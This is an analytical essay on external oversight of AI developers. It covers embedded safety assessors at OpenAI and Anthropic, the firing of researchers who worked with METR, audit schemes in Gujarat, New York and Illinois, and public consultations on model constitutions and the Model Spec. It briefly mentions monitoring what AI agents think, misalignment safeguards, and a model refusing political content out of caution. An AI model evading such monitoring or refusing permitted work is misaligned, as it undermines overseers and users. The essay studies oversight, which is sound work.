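Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three fired researchers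 said in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, though it may have good reasons to keep a personnel matter private, and the three researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. Both accounts would be partly true if the researchers did break the rules but OpenAI would have overlooked the breach in less critical employees.

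The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. An employee deciding whether to speak frankly to an assessor knows that the person in charge of speaking to METR lost his job, and that nobody has explained publicly which rule he broke. People who don't know what is forbidden are safest saying very little. Wang thought the message to her former colleagues was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". Mowshowitz noted that nobody at OpenAI had commented on the firings, but this silence could reflect either ordinary discretion or fear. Nobody has measured whether staff have become more guarded.

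In its statement, OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The approved list could even help, because an employee on it knows that the company has authorised the conversation. A written rule about what staff can tell assessors, and a promise not to punish anyone who follows it, would help more. OpenAI could publish such a rule without revealing anything about the three dismissals.

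### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

Most of the critics welcomed OpenAI's programme but said it was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Nathan Calvin called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI mentioned its commitments under the accord but not Altman's pledge.

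OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the access OpenAI has given so far. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". A researcher at OpenAI who could not read Slack and needed permission to speak to most colleagues would struggle to do the job.

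The lack of standards explains less than OpenAI suggests. Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month earlier without an industry standard, and METR had already published its proposals. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so assessors already had something to build on. Balesni says that in the week he left OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. If he is right, OpenAI was deliberately keeping access narrow, and the lack of a standard was not the main obstacle.

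OpenAI's better argument is that a pilot can lead to something larger. A company that has just had a serious security failure has some reason to let outsiders in gradually, and several of the current limits would matter less if they lasted only a few months. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results influence model release decisions, which an outsider needs to judge whether the tests matter. The details are not final, and OpenAI can still decide against it.

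Anthropic has come closer to its pledge. It chose its own assessor, METR, but is unlikely to have been looking for a lenient one, because METR has a record of criticising the company.

### Results by December 2026

As of December 2026, neither programme appears to have published an assessment, and there is no public evidence that an embedded assessor has changed a release, a safeguard or a training plan. METR published a report in November on the pace of Anthropic's research, but Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that this work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

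It is too early to fault the assessors for a lack of results. Transluce's six-week placement runs until about mid-January 2027, and Apollo Research's four-month placement runs until March if it began with the announcement. METR's six staff had been at Anthropic for about six weeks when the company postponed the training of its next model on 30 November. They could have influenced that decision, but neither METR nor Anthropic appears to have said they did.

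## Audits required by law and the choice of auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted embedded assessors voluntarily and negotiated the terms themselves. A law can instead require an audit, and Illinois passed such a law for AI developers in July 2026. But a compulsory audit can still be symbolic if the company picks a lenient auditor or nobody acts on the report. The Illinois audits do not start until 2028, so there are no results yet. Two older audit schemes, for factories in India and for hiring software in New York, have run long enough for researchers to measure what they achieved.

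### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The court that created the scheme added safeguards that look strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false reports. No audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. A factory that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

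According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator gave most reports only a formal review. Because the regulator did not follow up on the audits, industry went to court to have them abolished, but lost.

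Duflo and her coauthors worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half of the factories at random and made four changes for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
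- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at factories under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. This allowed the researchers to compare how honest the audits were under each system:

| Measure | Old system | New system |
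|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of factories as over the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% were. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

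About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the factories themselves. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories under the new system than in the comparison group, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though the researchers had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

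The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power more than 70% of the time when it found pollution more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than one and a half times the limit. Factories seem to have responded to honest audits only if they expected a serious penalty. By the counterfactual test, the new audits were substantive for the worst polluters and close to symbolic for factories slightly over the limit.

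This is also evidence that expecting a strict auditor leads companies to fix problems, but nobody has yet measured this effect at AI developers.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The researchers thought most of them would do little alone. Auditors could pocket a higher fee without doing more work, and random assignment would not help if the fee did not cover the measurements. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat checks. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped as soon as accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for that change, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. A legislature that copied only one or two of the changes could not be sure of the same result.

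Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. They warned that results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

### New York City's law on hiring software

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, an employer using such software has had to hire an independent auditor each year to test it for race and gender bias. The employer must also publish the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

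The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects and divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. According to AI Audits USA, a commercial website about these audits, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The law does not require an employer to fix or stop using software with a low ratio.

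In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. An employer that posted nothing was not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software does, and one that decides it does not can legally post nothing. Outsiders cannot tell that employer from one that is breaking the law.

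The count of 18 audits is therefore compatible with almost any level of compliance. The compliance rate would be 100% if only those 18 employers used software covered by the law, but 10% if 180 employers did. Wright and colleagues called this problem "null compliance".

The same discretion may make the published audits look better than they should. Nearly all those in the study reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because the software was fair, or because employers with bad results decided the law did not cover them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits by November 2024, but a larger collection does not solve this problem if employers with bad results do not publish their audits. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who called the law "absolutely toothless" and blamed employers'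 discretion for the low number of audits.

A regulator could have settled which employers the law covered by demanding their records. New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. In December 2025 the comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list four problems: inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, limited proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of the audits the law requires.

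AI Audits USA reports that the department examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. The engineers in Gujarat also got a very different result when they repeated someone else's inspection. However, the comptroller's review had no comparison group, and the possible violations may not be actual violations.

Relying on complaints works especially badly under this law because an applicant who never receives a notice may not know that software rejected them. Employers that hide their use of such software are therefore the least likely to face a complaint. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

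### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Both cases suggest that an audit requirement depends on an active regulator, and evidence on voluntary commitments is similar. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise if regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment.

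Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Regulators do not choose whom to watch at random, so this evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment. The facilities that volunteered without a threat may also have already planned to improve.

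If the same pattern holds for AI developers, their safety frameworks will be least reliable at the companies with the worst records, where the public most needs them. A regulator that watched only the company with the latest scandal would also miss part of the effect, because surveillance of competitors mattered too. California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit to check compliance.

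### Who picks the auditor under the new AI rules

Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside audit. California's AB 1405 is a bill to register AI auditors, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models contains promises about outside evaluation. The White House Accord also mentions outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | EU code of practice |
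|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The audited company | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer, but the fee cannot depend on the result | Left to the company and the auditor | Left to the developer and the evaluator |
| Who sees the report? | The public and the state, with redactions | The company, unless another law requires more | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
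| What follows a bad report? | A possible lawsuit and fine | No set consequence for the company | The developer must take it into account; the AI Office can investigate and fine |

None of the three takes the choice of auditor away from the company being audited, which was the first change in Gujarat.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other.

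The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official text that preceded the signed law, lets a developer pay its auditor but not make the payment depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report. It does not stop the developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

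On this point the bill is weaker than the old system in Gujarat. It doesn't limit how many years an auditor can work for the same developer, and it doesn't require a state certificate that an auditor could lose. An auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but nobody has to repeat the auditor's work, and the penalties apply to developers, not dishonest auditors.

SB 315 addresses New York City's problem of silent employers. It defines which companies are covered by their revenue and computing power, which leaves a company less room to decide that the law does not apply to it. Under the engrossed bill, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a state agency from January 2027, and the agency must publish a list of those that have filed. Outsiders could then check the list for companies that had not published an audit. A company might wrongly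 leave itself off the list, but few companies train models this large, and most of them are well known.

The audit would also cover whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which OpenAI's four embedded assessments leave out. The bill requires developers to comply with their frameworks, and the auditor must describe any material departures from the bill's requirements. If the misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex had been part of a framework covered by this law, the auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's reading was right. But the auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is any good. A developer could pass every year by following a weak framework exactly, which would be means–ends decoupling.

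An auditor would have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer had published. The developer could require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid note-taking. The access clause mentions materials but not interviews with staff. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the law strengthens protection for whistleblowers, including through an anonymous reporting process inside the company. But the engrossed bill's own protection covers safety staff who report to government authorities or to certain people within the company, not those who report to the outside auditor. After OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, employees elsewhere might want protection before talking to an auditor. Illinois's general whistleblower law may give them some protection.

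The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The attorney general and the state agency can request the report, but the engrossed bill lets the developer redact their copy too. If Illinois officials see only a redacted version, they may struggle to judge whether bad findings justify a lawsuit. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator received the auditor's readings directly.

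Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that only the attorney general can bring an enforcement action under the Illinois bill. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Since the bill covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, the largest first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. By comparison, the most polluting factories in Gujarat risked losing their electricity. Under the bill, a bad audit does not automatically delay a release, and a developer may launch several models between annual audits.

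An unfavorable report could still change a developer's decisions in other ways. Customers or investors might react to it, and the board could not easily claim to have missed a written finding. For some developers, these effects may matter more than the fine, depending on how much of the report remains after redaction.

### California's registry and the EU's code

AB 1405, which California legislators introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let members of the public report misconduct. It neither requires audits nor assigns auditors to companies. The registry could eventually help outsiders compare auditors' records, but false audit reports were common in Gujarat even though the state certified its auditors and could strike them off. Complaints also depend on someone knowing that something is wrong, and those most likely to know that an audit was too lenient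 would be the auditor's staff and the company that benefited from it.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models promise to run their own tests and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the models too. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer has made a serious search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

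These exceptions give developers some of the discretion that New York's employers have. But a signatory that uses no outside evaluator must explain why in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so an evaluation is more likely to affect the release than an annual audit in Illinois would be.

The possible penalties are also much larger. A developer that breaks the AI Act's rules on these models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so one with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The code does not specify an evaluation result that would block a release, so an alarming result still goes first to the developer, which decides whether the risk is acceptable.

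The AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This power is the closest any of these rules comes to the repeat checks in Gujarat. The Commission does not have to use it regularly, though, and it will not make the evaluators companies choose more careful if companies do not expect it to be used.

### Adapting the Gujarat reforms

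The four changes in Gujarat would need some adjustment for AI. A central fund would do little for METR's independence, because METR depends on developers for access rather than fees. A rule requiring developers to give access to an assessor they did not choose would do more. For-profit auditors would need protection from depending on developers for both fees and access.

Random assignment is harder when only a few organisations can do the work and each needs time to learn how a developer operates. Duflo and colleagues suggested that auditors in complex fields could stay with a company for more than a year, provided that someone other than the company assigned or rotated them. A public body could assign each AI developer an assessor for three years, and the assessor would then have no reason to please the developer to win another term.

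Repeat checks would also have to work differently for AI audits. In Gujarat each auditor took many readings, so a dishonest one was unlikely to avoid every check. If each reading has a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who fakes ten has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them will be checked. If the state re-examined one AI audit report in five, an auditor who writes one report a year would have an 80% chance of avoiding a check that year. Repeating a fifth of the tests within every report would be better.

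For that to work, the developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, along with its safeguards, and give the checkers access without warning, so that it could not prepare for them the way governments prepare for election observers. Even then, checkers could more easily repeat a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack than a judgement that its safeguards are adequate. Two honest assessors can disagree about whether safeguards are adequate, so a scheme that tied pay to agreement might teach them to give the answer they expected from each other.

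## Public consultations by OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 members of the public for their views on questions such as whether a chatbot should write campaign speeches. People can answer these questions without the technical skill that auditors need to judge whether an AI model's safeguards are adequate. In 2025 OpenAI also appointed a commission to advise it on its charitable work. In all three cases the company chose the subject and kept the final decision.

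### Arnstein's ladder

In the 1960s American anti-poverty programmes called for poor residents to take part in planning, and many cities went through the motions. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked the methods they used on eight rungs, according to how much power citizens had over the result:

| Rungs, from lowest to highest | What citizens can do |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Very little, because officials are trying to win their support or change their attitudes |
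| Informing, consultation, placation | Hear and be heard, or give advice, while officials decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Negotiate with officials, hold most of the votes, or run the programme |

Consultation includes surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings. Arnstein called it a sham when officials offered nothing else, because residents had no assurance that anyone would take their views into account. She also distrusted surveys whose respondents did not know their options. Poor mothers kept telling researchers that they most wanted small playgrounds, but she thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible.

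Officials sometimes listened anyway. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed lessons in how to shop, because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same storekeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood.

This consultation was real by the counterfactual test because the residents' answers changed the plan. But the residents had no power to require the change, and that lack of power was Arnstein's concern. A company can likewise act on what it learns from a consultation without giving anyone the power to make it do so next time.

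### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. A model judges which of two answers better fits a written list of principles, called the constitution, and training then favours answers like the preferred one. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to help write a constitution.

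For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools could not track race. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot studies without this filter had produced poor data. The filter was practical, but it excluded people who may be affected by the technology without having followed the news about it.

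Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a new principle could not give the model a way to report a crime.

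Huang and colleagues did not simply count the votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and each statement's score, called its group-aware consensus (GAC), was the product of the two groups' estimated rates of agreement:

$$GAC = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the participants, and 90% of them agree with a statement, but only half of group B does. About 77% of all participants agree, but the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution, the score it would get with 85% agreement in each group.

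*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but cautions that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring is stricter than majority rule because the larger group could not outvote the smaller one, but it only protects groups that Polis detects. A statement that troubled one in ten people in each group would still score 0.81 and pass.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, which made the later training easier to compare. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions to a model, they had 75 principles.

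Anthropic printed the public's principles beside its own 58 in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) and estimated that about half of the concepts overlapped. The public's list placed more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. One of its principles favoured answers that were "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities", a subject Anthropic's list did not specifically cover. About 15 of Anthropic's principles concerned matters such as an AI wanting power or threatening humanity, compared with only a handful of the public's, partly because the researchers had merged repeated ideas.

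Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's version and 72.4% for the company's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test for social stereotypes, the public's version was less biased in all nine categories. Human raters found the two about equally helpful and seem to have slightly preferred the company's version for harmlessness, by a margin only just statistically significant. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's version explained why the evidence shows it was real, while the company's version did not answer.

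These differences are consistent with those between the two lists, but the researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model follows a particular principle. A principle could therefore be voted into a constitution and have little effect on the model.

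Anthropic does not appear to have released the model trained on the public's list. But when it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle to Claude's constitution, drawn from the research on public input, that encouraged respect for disability rights.

By the counterfactual test, the consultation had a real but small effect. Anthropic's earlier list had no such principle, and the company credits the consultation for it. In the experiment, bias about disability also fell comparatively more than most other kinds of bias, so the principle may have affected the model's behavior. But if about half of the 75 public principles were new, Anthropic is known to have adopted one of more than 30 new principles, and its own staff chose which one.

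In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document. The company said in *Claude's new constitution* that it treats this document as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and that publishing it lets people give useful feedback. Readers are commenting on a text that Anthropic already uses, whereas the participants in 2023 could propose principles before anyone had drafted one.

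### OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It said it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller attempt that followed in August. It concerned the Model Spec, which states how OpenAI's models should behave. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

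OpenAI showed each participant 5 to 20 prompts, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Each prompt came with four possible answers. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria for judging them, all without reading the Model Spec.

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had an AI model read the Spec and rank the same answers. People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50%, so the result is good but less striking than it sounds. OpenAI also acknowledged that the ranker had been trained on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

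Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn this disagreement into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, an AI model suggested changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, then an AI model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher caught some points the automated method missed, such as participants' wish for a model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent.

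The proposals then went to an internal review. OpenAI said it would be less likely to accept changes at the higher levels of the Spec, where users and outside developers have less power to override the rules. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, lists three of the results:

| Proposal | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever its subject | Adopted | The earlier wording left room for interpretation |
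| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused | It could lead to political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and better safeguards |

Outsiders can follow the political clarification from the survey to the final text. Participants ranked answers to political prompts differently from the ranker. The Spec already allowed general persuasive content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. OpenAI kept that condition but referred to content for "an unspecified or broad audience", and added that the rule applied to every politician, party and topic. The new wording appears in the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which gives a persuasive speech for an imaginary candidate as an example of an acceptable answer.

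OpenAI published the participants' responses as a dataset, so outsiders can see the responses and the outcome, but not the internal review in between. The rule belongs to the top level of the Spec, where OpenAI had said it was least likely to accept changes, but this change clarified something the Spec already permitted. The clarification could still matter to a user if the model had been refusing to write about certain politicians out of caution.

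The decision on erotica was also a small concession for OpenAI, because the company had been leaning that way before the survey. According to the October Spec, many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first version came out in May 2024, and OpenAI was still exploring how to offer one. The survey supported this plan but did not bring it into effect.

OpenAI was probably right to refuse the proposal on tailored political content. Someone who wants help persuading a neighbour has little reason to think about what would happen if campaigns sent millions of such messages. OpenAI pointed out that its study recorded people's preferences on individual prompts, without asking them to consider wider effects on society. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also still prohibit campaign messages aimed at individuals or segments of the electorate, even if a person reviews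 each one before it goes out.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to move AI consultations up Arnstein's ladder. Arnstein was writing about residents who would live with the results of a plan for their own neighbourhood. Chatbot users may want something that harms other people, and giving them the final say would have weakened a rule that protects voters.

But OpenAI could reject almost any proposal by citing risks that the participants had not considered. It said it had set some suggestions aside "based on principle or feasibility". Arnstein used nearly the same words in 1969, when she complained that officials let citizens advise endlessly but kept the right to judge the "legitimacy or feasibility" of the advice. OpenAI could have explained the danger of mass targeting and asked the participants again. If they had changed their minds, the refusal would have had public support, and if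 they had not, OpenAI would have had to defend overruling them. The company conceded that it had not checked its final proposals with the participants.

### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

At the start of 2025, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the company planned to end that control in a restructuring that would make it easier to raise money. In April, OpenAI convened a commission to advise on the nonprofit's future work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem*, the members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and the president of a large Californian health foundation, and they had 90 days to produce a preliminary report.

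OpenAI's board described the task of its nonprofit's advisers as gathering views on how "OpenAI's philanthropy can address long-term systemic issues" (OpenAI, 2025). The company did not ask them about control. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit*, noted that the appointments came just when the company needed support for its plan to remove the nonprofit's control. On Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, this resembles placation, in which officials give a few hand-picked people an advisory role.

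On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would remain in control after all. The commissioners had been in place for about three weeks and did not submit their report until 16 July. *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Huerta, Lozano et al., 2025) urged OpenAI to strengthen the nonprofit's independence and its commitment to safety.

They also spoke on a subject that OpenAI had not opened to them, which delegates in Vietnam could not safely do about one-party rule. According to an Associated Press article in Newsday, they said that a nonprofit should continue to control OpenAI because its technology was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern. But by July they were endorsing a decision that OpenAI had announced ten weeks earlier. Their recommendations were not binding, so they could at most make that decision more embarrassing to reverse.

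The attorneys general of California and Delaware had much more influence. Both are responsible for protecting charitable assets in their states, and OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. They could have sued to stop the restructuring. OpenAI said in May that it had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both offices.

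When OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025, the two attorneys general agreed not to oppose it, on certain conditions. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business, and its Safety and Security Committee, to which Transluce can now take its findings, gained clear authority to halt the release of a model. The attorneys general may not have been the only cause of the reversal in May, because Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the plan and former employees had also objected to it. But unlike the commission, which could only make requests, the attorneys general obtained terms that OpenAI had to accept.

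The commission may have had more effect on the subject it was asked about. The day after its report came out, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organisations, which it later named the People-First AI Fund, echoing the report's title. OpenAI must have started preparing the fund before the report was public. It may have been responding to what the commissioners had already told it, or it may have planned a fund anyway.

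### Whether companies consult only on cheap questions

Critics can say that companies consult the public only when they have little to lose from the answer, and the three cases mostly support this. Anthropic's participants discussed how a chatbot should answer, but not whether the company should build a more powerful one. OpenAI asked people to rank answers to prompts it had selected, so they could not raise other questions, such as when it should release its next model. The changes known to have followed, a principle about disability and a clearer sentence about politics, were unlikely to reduce either company's revenue. Control of OpenAI was worth a great deal of money, and OpenAI excluded it from the commission's task.

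The companies may also have chosen these subjects for innocent reasons. People know what they want from a chatbot, but few could judge confidential test results in the days before a launch. Companies may reasonably start with easy questions while they work out how to run a consultation. Both exercises on model behaviour were experiments, and the organisers described their limits at length.

This explanation does not cover every subject the companies have left out. Nobody needs technical training to say whether a chatbot should carry advertising, how long a company should keep people's conversations, or whether it should sell its models to the military. These questions are largely about values, and they affect the public as much as the wording of a rule on political speeches does. The public's answers could also cost a company a lot of money. If a company consulted the public on one of these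 questions and then accepted an answer it disliked, that would be good evidence against the charge.

The companies' defenders can reply that public input on model behaviour is worth having even if it gives people no power over releases or ownership. If a company's models hold a billion conversations a day, a rule that matters in only one in 10,000 affects 100,000 conversations a day. Developers may also be honestly mistaken about what people need, as the planners in Denver were. Anthropic's staff had written 58 principles without specifically addressing disability, and a consultation brought the subject to their attention.

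This is a good reason to hold such consultations, but the companies want more from them than better products. OpenAI listed greater legitimacy for its decisions as a key goal. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that methods like this one help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. That claim is too strong for a survey of 1,000 people who never saw the proposed rules and could not approve or reject them. Their answers can support a particular rule about political speeches, but they are not public consent to OpenAI's other plans.

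OpenAI could give participants some control without letting them remove a safeguard. Its reviewers could approve two versions of a rule as safe enough, publish both, and promise to adopt whichever one participants prefer. Participants would then make the final choice, though it might be a minor one.

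## What outsiders can check in each form

OpenAI did not publish the internal review in its consultation, and safety frameworks and audits leave outsiders with a similar gap. Outsiders can usually see documents from before and after a decision, but not how staff reached it. An assessor inside the company may see that too.

| Form | What anyone can verify from public records | What only an assessor with inside access can verify | What nobody can observe directly |
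|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The wording and date of each version, and whether promised documents appeared on time | Whether staff ran the tests as described, and whether the safeguards covered every use of a model | Whether the company would have built the same safeguards without a framework |
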